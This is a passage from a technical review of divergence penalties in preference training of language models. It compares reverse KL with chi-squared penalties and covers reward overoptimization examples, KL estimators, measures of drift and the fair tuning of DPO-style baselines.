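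The slope of h gives the effective strength of the penalty at each response. Differentiating gives 1/(β·u·f″(u)), where f″ is the second derivative, while the slope under reverse KL is 1/β at every response. In effect, each divergence is a reverse KL penalty whose coefficient changes with how far the response has already moved:

- β·u under chi-squared, and β·(1 + u) under mixed chi-squared
- β/u under forward KL, and β/(1 + u) under Jensen–Shannon

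Under mixed chi-squared, a response that has become nine times as likely has a coefficient of 10β. A further gain in its proxy reward then raises its log-probability a tenth as much as it would under reverse KL with the same β. A developer couldn't reproduce this by applying one fixed curve to the reward model's output, because h depends on β and on λ, which differs between prompts. A response that scores 2 might be exceptional on one prompt and ordinary on another, and it would lose most of its advantage only on the prompt where it is exceptional.

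If the proxy equals the gold reward apart from a constant for each prompt, reverse KL's guaranteed win on proxy reward is also a win on gold reward, so no other divergence can do better at the same reverse KL. Mixed chi-squared can do better only if the proxy contains an error and compressing the top of the scale reduces the harm from that error.

A change of divergence can counteract some errors in the proxy reward. Kallus studies the case in which people's choices depend on the reward gap through some curve other than the Bradley–Terry sigmoid. Suppose the noise in their judgements follows a normal distribution, and every comparison is against the same ordinary response. A response that is truly one standard deviation better wins 84% of the time, and one that is three standard deviations better wins 99.87% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts these rates into gaps of 1.7 and 6.6.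 The second gap is about four times the first instead of three, so the proxy exaggerates the advantage of the best responses. A concave h counteracts this exaggeration, and a convex one makes it worse. But β and λ determine the shape of h without regard to the preference data, so the correction is the right size only by luck. Kallus's methods avoid the problem by learning policies without assuming a particular preference curve.

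If the proxy ranks responses in the wrong order, no f-divergence can correct the order, because h is always increasing. Changing the divergence can only reduce how strongly the policy follows that ranking.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) offers a related interpretation, in which a penalty on the policy guards against worst-case changes to the reward. For a general f, the worst case lowers a response's reward by β·f′(u), up to a constant. A response that has become ten times more likely loses 2.3β more than one whose probability hasn't changed under reverse KL, and 11.3β more under mixed chi-squared. At the optimum, all the responses that the policy still gives have the same reward after this deduction. Choosing a divergence is then like guessing how quickly the proxy's overestimates grow as the policy comes to favour a response. A bad guess lowers gold reward, either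 by exposing the policy to errors or by discounting scores that were right.

### Four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses, including two rare ones whose rarity depends on a number n, set to 10 here. They compare the two penalties across values of β, but the table sets β separately for each penalty so that both optimal policies have a reverse KL of 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The resulting values of β are 0.305 for reverse KL and 0.125 for mixed chi-squared.

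| Response | Reference policy | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reverse KL optimum | Mixed chi-squared optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (safe) | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 59.2% | 73.4% |
| Second (underrated) | 5% | 0 | 1 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Third (overrated) | 5% | 1 | 0 | 30.5% | 21.9% |
| Fourth (poor) | 40% | 0 | 0 | 9.2% | 4.2% |

The proxy's error comes from missing data. The developer knows that one of the two rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. Ten comparisons contain twenty responses, and there is a 12% chance that they include neither rare response. If neither appears, the data fit both possibilities equally well, and we assume in this example that the reward model learns the wrong one.

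Both optimal policies put too much probability on the third response, but the mixed chi-squared policy puts less there and more on the safe response. Gold reward is 0.372 under mixed chi-squared and 0.307 under reverse KL, which is barely above the reference policy's 0.300.

If the proxy is instead correct, the third response really is worth 1 and the second 0. The policies don't change, because they depend only on the proxy, but the gold reward now equals the proxy reward. Reverse KL necessarily has the higher gold reward, 0.601 against 0.586. The next table shows both cases over a range of drifts.

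| Reverse KL from the reference policy | Wrong proxy: reverse KL | Wrong proxy: mixed chi-squared | Correct proxy: reverse KL | Correct proxy: mixed chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.329 | 0.334 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
| 0.15 | 0.335 | 0.355 | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.372 | 0.601 | 0.586 |
| 1.00 | 0.238 | 0.285 | 0.727 | 0.715 |

With the wrong proxy, the mixed chi-squared curve is higher in every row. Over all values of β, reverse KL peaks at 0.335, at a drift of about 0.15, and mixed chi-squared peaks at 0.373, at a drift of about 0.44. The best gain over the reference policy is roughly twice as large with mixed chi-squared as with reverse KL. A well-tuned reverse KL penalty falls short here, and early stopping along its curve wouldn't make up the difference. This is a counterexample to the strongest skeptical claim, that a change of divergence can only move the policy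 along the same curve.

In this example, at a drift of 0.5 nats, mixed chi-squared loses only 0.015 relative to reverse KL if the proxy is right and gains 0.065 if it is wrong, so it does better on average when the chance of a wrong proxy is above about 19%. This advantage is at a fixed drift and doesn't always carry over to the peak. If the proxy is equally likely to be right or wrong, each rare response has an average gold reward of 0.5, the same as the safe one. The policy can then gain only by avoiding the poor response, and its average gold reward approaches 0.5 under either penalty as β falls.

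The results in this example also depend on n. At n = 100, each rare response has a probability of 0.5% under the reference policy, and the best gold reward with the wrong proxy is 0.418 for reverse KL and 0.478 for mixed chi-squared. As n grows, both rewards approach the 0.5 that the safe response would earn on its own, but mixed chi-squared approaches it much faster. So this example doesn't establish that tuning is hopeless for reverse KL. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to support that claim.

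Pure chi-squared does better still when the proxy is wrong, earning 0.41 at 0.5 nats, but when the proxy is correct it earns 0.57, less than either of the others. If β is 0.3 or lower, it never gives the second or fourth response. The second response is the best of the four when the proxy is wrong, and samples from a policy that never gives it can't show this.

The main result reverses in a third case, where the proxy is the same but the third response deserves its score of 1 and the safe one is worth nothing. The error is now in the middling score of the common response, and the exceptional score is correct. At 0.5 nats, the true reward is 0.305 under reverse KL and 0.219 under mixed chi-squared. This loss of 0.086 is larger than the gain in Huang and colleagues' version, and both occur because mixed chi-squared moves probability from the third response to the first.

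An example with four responses therefore can't settle which penalty suits real reward models, because the winner depends on the gold rewards chosen for the example. A real model chooses among a vast number of responses to each prompt, the proxy's errors vary in size across common and rare responses, and nobody knows all the true rewards. The example also uses the exact optimum, so it leaves out any effect of the path training takes, such as the one in the experiments with reference resets.

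## Choosing the measure of drift for a matched comparison

The four-response example compared policies at equal reverse KL, but such policies can still differ greatly by another measure. In the invented example below, a broad policy shifts probability between two common responses, while a narrow policy makes a response that the reference policy almost never gives more likely. The chi-squared values omit the factor of one half, so adding 1 to them gives the coverage coefficient.

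| | Reference policy | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First common response | 50% | 90% | 46.68% |
| Second common response | 49.99% | 9.998% | 46.67% |
| Rare response | 0.01% | 0.002% | 6.65% |
| Reverse KL from the reference | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0.64 | 44 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The narrow policy has drifted almost 70 times as far as the broad one by chi-squared, but the broad policy has drifted more than seven times as far by forward KL. A comparison "at equal drift" therefore means little without a stated measure.

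### How the measure can decide the winner

Training with a divergence penalty gives the most proxy reward for a given amount of that divergence, and the most gold reward too if the proxy is accurate. Matching runs on reverse KL therefore favors the method trained with a reverse KL penalty, and the same is true of chi-squared.

In the four-response example, at a reverse KL of 0.5 nats, the reverse KL optimum has a chi-squared of 1.59 and the mixed chi-squared optimum has a chi-squared of 1.04. Matching on chi-squared instead lets the mixed policy train further, to a reverse KL of 0.70. The table gives gold reward under both ways of matching.

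| Case | Reverse KL policy | Mixed policy, matched on reverse KL | Mixed policy, matched on chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy is right | 0.601 | 0.586 | 0.636 |
| The proxy overrates the rare response | 0.307 | 0.372 | 0.356 |
| The proxy overrates the common response | 0.305 | 0.219 | 0.281 |

When the proxy is right, which penalty wins depends on the measure of drift. In the other two cases, the proxy's error matters more than the measure, and the same penalty wins either way, though by a smaller margin under chi-squared. A win is much harder to dismiss if it holds under both ways of matching.

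A formal drift budget still requires choosing a measure. Kallus fixes the f-divergence averaged over prompts at a number κ and rescales each learned policy to meet it. This makes policies comparable under one f, but it doesn't establish which κ in chi-squared corresponds to a given κ in reverse KL.

### Six candidates

| Measure | What it captures | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
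| Whole-response reverse KL | Total change, weighted by what the trained policy now writes | Samples from every trained policy, scored under both models | Grows with length and counts harmless changes |
| Per-token reverse KL | Average change at each token | The same samples | Can be tiny when a long response has changed a lot in total |
| Forward KL | Whether the policy still gives the reference policy's usual responses | One pool of reference samples, which every policy can score | Hardly moves when a rare response becomes common |
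| Chi-squared | How many times likelier the policy's typical output has become | The same samples as reverse KL, but often far more of them | A handful of samples can settle the estimate |
| Proxy reward gained | How hard training has pushed on the reward model | Almost nothing, since training computes it anyway | Has no common scale across direct preference methods |
| Loss of unrelated abilities | Damage outside the training task | Thousands of benchmark questions per policy | Can stay near zero while the policy exploits the reward |

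### The case against KL across optimizers

Gao and colleagues explain that PPO used much more KL than best-of-n because each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL grows roughly with log n. They also argue that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

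A stock phrase shows how large the first effect can be. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly!", the trained policy always does, and nothing else about the answers changes. The reverse KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats, even though the change might not affect quality. Chi-squared is no better, at 99, and forward KL is infinite because the trained policy never uses the other openings.

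When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO began with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

But proxy reward is also biased. In the penalty sweep, penalized runs reached a given gold reward at a higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs did. Penalized runs therefore look worse when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, as long as gold reward is still rising, even though the penalty makes no difference when gold reward is plotted against KL.

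The objection to measuring drift with KL is weaker when comparing two PPO runs with different penalties, but it still applies because a chi-squared penalty is meant to distribute drift differently than a KL penalty does.

### The KL of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues computed the KL of best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which follows if no two responses tie on reward and each response is very unlikely.

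1. For each response, let t be the share of the reference policy's output that scores below it. For a random response from the reference policy, t is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Best-of-n keeps the response with the highest t. All n draws fall below a given t with probability tⁿ, so the winner's t has density n·tⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio u for that response.
3. KL is the average of log u over winners, which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log t]. The average of log t over winners is −1/n, and substituting it gives the formula.

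*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the corresponding expression is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for chi-squared divergence and n − 1 − log n for forward KL.

| | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| Chi-squared | 7.26 | 499 |
| Forward KL | 12.2 | 992 |

Going from 16 samples to 1,000 roughly triples the drift by reverse KL and multiplies it by 69 by chi-squared.

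Several earlier papers treated the KL formula for best-of-n as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n gave the better answer every time, the KL would be only log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

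The formula's error depends on how likely individual responses are. If the reference policy gives no response a probability above δ, the formula overstates KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16 this bound is 480δ, which is negligible for paragraphs of free text. At n = 1,000 it is about two million times δ, so guaranteeing an error under 0.01 requires δ below about 5 in a billion. Long answers can easily meet that condition, unlike answers to a prompt that calls for one word. When n times the probability of the best response is much larger than 1, the error grows without limit. Mroueh shows that the formula is still an upper bound when different responses share a reward, and that it is exact when rewards are continuous and no two responses tie.

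Any error in the formula overstates KL. If that happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n used even less KL than they reported, and the gap to PPO was wider. Beirami and colleagues propose a replacement that uses only the selected response's probability under the reference policy and never exceeds the old formula. They conjecture, without proof, that its average is still an upper bound on the true KL.

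### Estimating KL from samples

No such formula exists for a trained policy, and there are too many possible responses to sum over. The simplest way to estimate the KL is to sample responses from the trained policy and average log u. This estimate is correct on average, but log u is negative for some responses, so an estimate from few samples can be negative even though the true KL never is.

A popular alternative, known as k3, adds 1/u − 1 to each log-ratio. The extra term averages zero under the trained policy, and the sum is never negative. But 1/u is very large for a response that is likely under the reference policy but very unlikely under the trained one. The estimate is far too high when the sample includes such a response and slightly too low when it doesn't.

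Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured how much the choice of estimator matters. They used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the plain average gave a KL of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. With ten responses per prompt, k3's standard deviation was still 0.79 and its average estimate was still too low, which they attribute to numerical instability.

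Their own estimator samples a response and, at each position, computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, rather than relying on the token that was sampled. It then adds up these values. Statisticians call this technique Rao–Blackwellization. The estimate is correct on average, never negative, and at least as precise as the plain average. Its standard deviation in the test was 0.11. The extra arithmetic is small compared with the computation needed to run the models.

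*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also covers k2, which is half the squared log-ratio and a biased estimate of KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that k3 gives a biased gradient, so an estimator that measures KL well can still be a poor training penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses a shortcut to approximate forward KL in direct preference training. It averages the log-ratio on held-out preferred responses and reverses the sign. The approximation works if developers first fine-tuned the reference policy on preferred responses of the same kind. Win rates rose and then fell as the square root of this quantity increased, much as they did with reverse KL.

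### Why chi-squared is harder to estimate

The narrow policy has a true chi-squared of 44. If we estimate it by averaging (u − 1)² over 1,000 responses drawn from the reference policy, there is a 90% chance that the rare response never appears, and the estimate is then 0.004. If the rare response appears once, the estimate is 441.

Sampling from the trained policy works better, because chi-squared is also the average of u over that policy's responses, minus 1. For the narrow policy, 100 samples would give roughly 44 ± 17. Chi-squared is much harder to estimate for long responses. Suppose the log-ratios of a trained policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 10, so that reverse KL is 10 nats. The average of 1/u over those responses must be 1, so the variance must be 20. A thousand samples are then enough to estimate KL to within about 0.14.

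The average of u in the same case is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Half of that average comes from responses with log-ratios above 30, which the policy produces about once in 260,000 samples. An estimate from a thousand samples will usually be far too low, and the researcher couldn't tell this from the sample. A chi-squared penalty could be reducing the probability of these responses, and a small evaluation would miss the difference.

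Researchers can plot log(1 + χ²), which is in nats like KL and is never smaller than reverse KL. For best-of-n it is 2.11 at n = 16 and 6.22 at n = 1,000, close to the KL values. They can also report a high percentile of the log-ratio, such as the 99th, which a thousand samples can estimate reasonably well. This percentile shows whether some responses have become vastly more likely, although it isn't a measure of chi-squared.

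### Response length and averaging over prompts

Whole-response KL is a sum over tokens, so a policy that makes the same small change at every token doubles its KL by writing answers twice as long. Chi-squared grows much faster because, if the changes at different tokens are independent, the tokens' coverage coefficients (one plus chi-squared) multiply. A chi-squared of 0.05 per token comes to about 17,000 over 200 tokens and about 300 million over 400, while reverse KL rises only from about 5 to 10.

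Preference training often lengthens answers, so this is a practical problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested how well response length alone predicts the log-ratio. Length predicted it better in a 1-billion-parameter model than in larger ones, and better when the KL budget was small. A length penalty changed the curve of win rate against KL but didn't stop overoptimization.

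Dividing by length creates a different distortion. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen extra material, such as a worked solution. One version gave five-token answers and drifted 4.10 nats per token, the most in the study, but only 20.6 nats per response. Another averaged 553 tokens and drifted 0.09 nats per token, or 40.4 per response. Across the 27 versions, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.148, so versions matched on one measure could still differ widely on the other. The correlation would presumably be higher when comparing two penalties on one task, because lengths would vary far less than the 5 to 622 tokens in this study.

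Averaging KL over prompts also hides how drift is distributed among them. A policy that drifts 5 nats on every prompt has the same mean KL as one that drifts 50 nats on a tenth of the prompts and does not drift on the rest. The second policy may have found an exploit that works only on certain questions. With chi-squared, the worst prompts dominate the average. Under the normal model above, a single prompt at 15 nats contributes about 22 times as much as 999 prompts at 10 nats combined. Averaging log(1 + χ²) over prompts avoids this but understates the drift on the worst prompts, so the spread across prompts is worth reporting as well.

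### Does drift predict lost abilities?

One reason to limit drift is to preserve the model's existing abilities. If one measure of drift reliably predicted the loss of those abilities, researchers would have a reason to prefer it as the common axis.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for such a measure. They trained a small network on two image tasks, trained it further on one (telling odd digits from even), and measured how much it forgot of the other (recognizing clothes). A curve predicting forgetting from forward KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation. Reverse KL explained 93%, total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) 80%, and measures of change in the network's weights 58% or less. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the figure for KL was 71%. Forward KL's lead over reverse KL is small and comes from the toy experiment.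 They did not compare chi-squared.

Later results are weaker. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured per-token KL on the training data after teaching two models new facts. On synthetic news, higher KL was associated with more forgetting, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation is based on only six training runs, so even the signs are uncertain. Davion and Rui found that the change in accuracy on older tasks had a correlation of −0.480 with KL per response and only −0.188 with KL per token. As expected, more drift was associated with lower accuracy on both measures, but neither correlation is strong enough for drift to replace a direct test.

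*TMS* (2026) proves that, for any score between 0 and 1, the average score on a set of prompts changes by at most the average of √(2·KL) over those prompts. This bound is loose. A KL of 0.005 nats guarantees only that the score changes by at most 0.1, and a KL of 0.5 nats or more guarantees nothing. Applying the bound to old tasks also requires measuring KL on their prompts, whereas preference training usually tracks KL on its own prompts.

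So researchers need to test abilities directly, and with more than factual questions. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared post-training methods on models of up to 80 billion parameters and found pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour as well as in knowledge. Preference optimization did less damage than instruction tuning and sometimes recovered lost abilities. A test of abilities may therefore show little difference between two preference penalties, even if one led to far more reward exploitation.

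### A protocol for matched comparisons

No single measure of drift is neutral, and the easiest remedy is to use several. Most of the compute goes into training the runs and sampling from them, and almost every measure can be computed from the same samples. A comparison between reverse KL and another penalty could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix everything the penalties share.** Besides the reference policy and the proxy, that includes the gold model, the held-out prompts, the sampling temperature and the length limit. Sweep each penalty's coefficient far enough to include its peak.
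2. **Name the main axis before training.** Whole-response reverse KL is a sensible choice when the claim is that chi-squared does better, because it tends to favour the incumbent. Add log(1 + χ²), or a high percentile of the log-ratio, as the axis that tends to favour the challenger.
3. **Save checkpoints throughout each run and draw several responses per prompt from each.** Estimate KL with the exact next-token calculation, both per response and per token, and record response length. Score one fixed pool of reference responses under every checkpoint for forward KL. For chi-squared, report how much of the estimate comes from the largest 1% of ratios. If most of it does, treat the number as a rough lower estimate.
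4. **Plot whole curves of gold reward against every axis, including proxy reward where the methods share a reward model.** A comparison at one matched point can catch one method before its peak and the other after it. Report peak reward separately.
5. **Repeat each important setting with several seeds and show every run.** Davion and Rui's intervals cover only the choice of test questions, because they trained each version once. Amini and colleagues trained five times with each of two KL estimators and found that reward and KL varied much more between runs with the plain one. Uncertainty in the gap between two curves should therefore include both prompts and seeds.
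6. **Test unrelated abilities at the peaks and at a few matched drifts.** Include instruction following and default behaviour along with knowledge.
7. **Publish the code settings.** *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that one recipe gives different numbers in three common training libraries because they average the loss differently, and recommends recording the KL estimator and where it enters training.

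If the chi-squared curve is higher on the reverse KL axis by more than the variation between seeds, the choice of axis can't easily explain the win. If it is higher only on the chi-squared axis, the result may just reflect the advantage each penalty has on its own measure.

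## What counts as a well-tuned reverse KL baseline

If a chi-squared curve lies above a reverse KL curve, the divergence may be the cause, or the researchers may have trained the reverse KL policy at a poor learning rate. To rule out the second explanation, they need a baseline that performs close to the best a reverse KL penalty can achieve. They should search over the penalty coefficient, the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the checkpoint at which training stops. They should give every method about the same number of trials, and extend any search range whose best value lies at one end. They should also choose the best setting on one set of prompts and report its gold reward on another. These criteria also apply to the published results for χPO and to Laidlaw and colleagues' coefficient sweeps.

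The search should include the choice of checkpoint because runs with a weak penalty have to be stopped earlier than runs with a strong one. A study that scores only the last step of each run favors whichever penalty happened to make the score level off near its peak.

Researchers can easily tune one method more than another without noticing. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three values of β to search for DPO. For a normalized variant of DPO, it lists three values of β and five of an extra parameter, which allows up to 15 settings. The variant then has an advantage even if the extra parameter does nothing, because the best of 15 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of three.

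### Why a shared β is not a fair control

Using the same β for every divergence gives mixed chi-squared a stronger penalty than reverse KL, so the comparison is not controlled. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the DPO loss for a general f-divergence as −log σ(β·f′(u_w) − β·f′(u_l)), where u_w and u_l are the preferred and rejected responses' probabilities under the trained model divided by their probabilities under the reference model. Suppose training has made the preferred response ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely. The difference f′(u_w) − f′(u_l) is then about 4.6 for reverse KL, where f′(u) = log u + 1, and about 14.5 for mixed chi-squared, where f′(u) = u + log u.

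| Divergence | f′(u_w) − f′(u_l) | Implied chance of preferring the first response, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.3 | 56% |
| Reverse KL | 4.6 | 61% |
| Forward KL | 9.9 | 73% |
| Mixed chi-squared | 14.5 | 81% |

If people prefer the first response 80% of the time, the mixed chi-squared loss is already near its minimum for this pair, where u_w is 100 times u_l. Ordinary DPO would keep increasing that ratio until u_w is about a million times u_l.

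No fixed factor converts coefficients between the two penalties. When all the ratios are close to 1, a mixed chi-squared penalty with coefficient β/2 acts like a reverse KL penalty with coefficient β. But matching the two at a tenfold increase, as in the earlier table of rare responses, required a mixed coefficient about a fifth of the reverse KL one. The conversion also depends on whether chi-squared is defined with a factor of one half. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) omits the factor and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) includes it, so a coefficient of 0.05 in the first has the same effect as 0.1 in the second.

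Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar problem in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, where they varied the shape of the loss but not the divergence. They trained summarization policies with six losses, including DPO's and a squared loss known as IPO. For each β they used two learning rates and scored a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge. The squared loss and a truncated version of it did best at β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The best win rates were similar across losses and came at similar KL, so a study that fixed β at either value would have made some losses look better than others that perform about as well when tuned.

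Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the losses treat a pair of responses that the policy already separates widely. The squared loss narrows the gap between the two responses, while DPO's loss keeps widening it, though ever more weakly. With a different judge, the best β was between 0.1 and 1 for every loss, so even a careful search finds the best β only for the scoring method it uses.

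### Settings borrowed from other studies

Researchers often save money by reusing a published β and learning rate, but this can work badly. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters over grids of β and learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained with the best setting rated about 295 Elo points above the one trained with the worst, which means it would win about 84.5% of pairwise comparisons between them. The worst settings produced models that scored lower than the model before preference training.

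In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the best settings did not carry over well between datasets or model sizes. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the setting that did best on one preference dataset was the worst of the nine they tried on another. At 4 billion, the best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst one available. They acknowledge that some of their grids were too narrow to locate an optimum. On their main dataset, the best β by overall score was 0.01 at every model size, which was the lowest value they tried.

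Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 across six combinations of model and task. Some tasks are less sensitive to tuning. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences in results between values of β and between learning rates when a small model learned to detect paraphrases. The preferred response in that task was just the correct label, which leaves much less room for error than open-ended writing does.

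### Peak reward and sensitivity

Two methods can have the same peak reward and differ greatly at other settings. Suppose each has 24 possible settings and earns a gold reward of 1 at its best setting, but one earns 0.5 at every other setting and the other earns 0.9. The methods tie if a developer tries every setting. If the developer can try only four settings, chosen at random, and keeps the best, the average reward is 0.58 for the first method and 0.92 for the second.

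Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, found a mild version of this pattern. They compared DPO with two methods that divide log-probabilities by response length: LN-DPO, which keeps the reference policy, and SimPO, which drops it and requires the preferred response to lead by a margin. They trained a Phi-3 Medium model on safety and helpfulness data, using a separate reward model as the gold standard and roughly 86,000 GPU-hours. At their best settings, the three methods had average gold scores within 0.05 points of one another, with DPO at 1.6. DPO won 47.5% of comparisons with SimPO when each method was represented by its best policy, and 44.3% when each was represented by its 75th-percentile policy.

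They call DPO's drop sharp and recommend judging methods by what a limited search is likely to find. The recommendation is sensible, but their β ranges, which span a factor of 50 for DPO and 2.5 for SimPO, complicate the evidence. They widened each range until results levelled off or became erratic, but DPO's wider range still gives it more chances to perform badly. Measured sensitivity depends on the range, so a fair comparison needs a common rule for setting it, such as covering the same span of drift under every method.

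A method can have low KL because its answers are short or because it has learned little, so Ahrabian and colleagues' KL figures also need careful interpretation. At its best setting, SimPO had about 21% less KL than DPO, but its answers were also 23% shorter, so its KL per token was slightly higher. LN-DPO's KL per token was still about 12% lower than DPO's. Among the top 10% of settings, DPO had the lowest KL, which Ahrabian and colleagues attribute to the many DPO runs that had learned little beyond the starting model.

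More recently, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, varied β while training a Mistral 7B model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO did fairly well at β = 0.01 and much worse at every other value tested, sometimes falling below the starting model. SimPO held up better. Liao and colleagues were arguing for a method that adjusts its margin automatically, but DPO's poor results outside a narrow range of β fit what Mahadik and colleagues found.

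None of these studies compared reverse KL with chi-squared. They show that DPO can be quite sensitive, which is a reason to distrust a single DPO run as a baseline. A separate test is needed to find out whether a chi-squared penalty is less sensitive.

### Eight methods under the same search

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the broadest test of tuned direct preference methods, using about 651 GPU-days. They trained a Llama 3B model to summarize Reddit posts, and Llama 3B, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B models to follow general instructions. They then repeated the comparison with Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B models on mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

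The search didn't always follow the plan of at least six values of β and four learning rates per method. On the Llama models, they skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO because results had worsened steadily as the rate fell, and they used only one rate for SimPO at 8 billion parameters. On mathematics, they tried six values of β for DPO, but 11 values and several margins for SimPO. Most of the extra tuning went to the methods competing with DPO, so it can't explain why DPO kept up with them.

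The methods differ in how they score a response and how they use the scores. The score is either the response's log-ratio to a reference policy or a quantity computed from the trained policy's own probabilities, such as the odds of producing the response. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, whereas a pointwise loss raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's separately. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard both report the percentage of comparisons won, as judged by a language model, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

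| Method | Type of loss | AlpacaEval, best setting | AlpacaEval, mean of best three | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 |
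| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 |

After tuning, DPO's best scores are the lowest among the pairwise methods on both AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. The gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, which is about 0.8 points on AlpacaEval and two on ArenaHard, so no rival clearly beat it. ORPO has the highest AlpacaEval score but is more sensitive to its settings than DPO, since the average of its best three settings is below DPO's.

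The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is much larger, at 5.1 points on AlpacaEval. None of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four gives a larger gap. The distinction mattered less in summarization, where seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and on general instructions with the 3-billion-parameter model, where all AlpacaEval scores fell between 10.3 and 11.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to change each prompt's average score, which doesn't improve the ranking. They expect this to hurt only when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model, and a toy experiment with small networks showed that pattern.

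The plots of quality against KL used the best learning rate at each β. At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise methods reached higher quality, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The plots showed no clear separation between methods at 3 billion parameters.

This work compares loss functions, so it bears on chi-squared only by analogy. The χPO loss is pairwise, like DPO's, and differs from it only in the score. In the main comparison, changing the score made no consistent difference to quality after tuning each method. If a chi-squared score behaves the same way, χPO's peak quality should roughly match DPO's.

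An appendix to the same paper tests one other divergence, and the results give a reason to doubt the analogy. On mathematics, a pairwise loss with a forward KL score averaged 0.267 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.284 with the 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.302 and 0.328 for DPO. The deficit of 0.044 at the larger size is about three times the average gap between pairwise and pointwise methods at that size. The choice of divergence can therefore change the peak score, although reverse KL had the higher peak here. The forward KL search was also less thorough. At 14 billion parameters it used a single learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while DPO and most other methods did best at 3 × 10⁻⁷.

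This search isn't complete either, if a range should be extended whenever the best value lies at its edge. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, five of the eight methods, including DPO, did best at the highest or lowest learning rate tested. All the methods might improve with a wider search, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### How a search inflates its best score

Searching many settings creates a statistical problem because the highest score in a sweep is partly luck. Suppose 24 settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 2 points.

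1. The chance that one error is below z standard errors is Φ(z), the normal distribution function.
2. The chance that all 24 errors are below z standard errors is Φ(z)²⁴. This is the distribution of the largest error.
3. The average of that distribution is about 1.95 standard errors, so the best setting looks about 3.9 points better than it is.

| Settings tried | Average inflation of the best score, in points |
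|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

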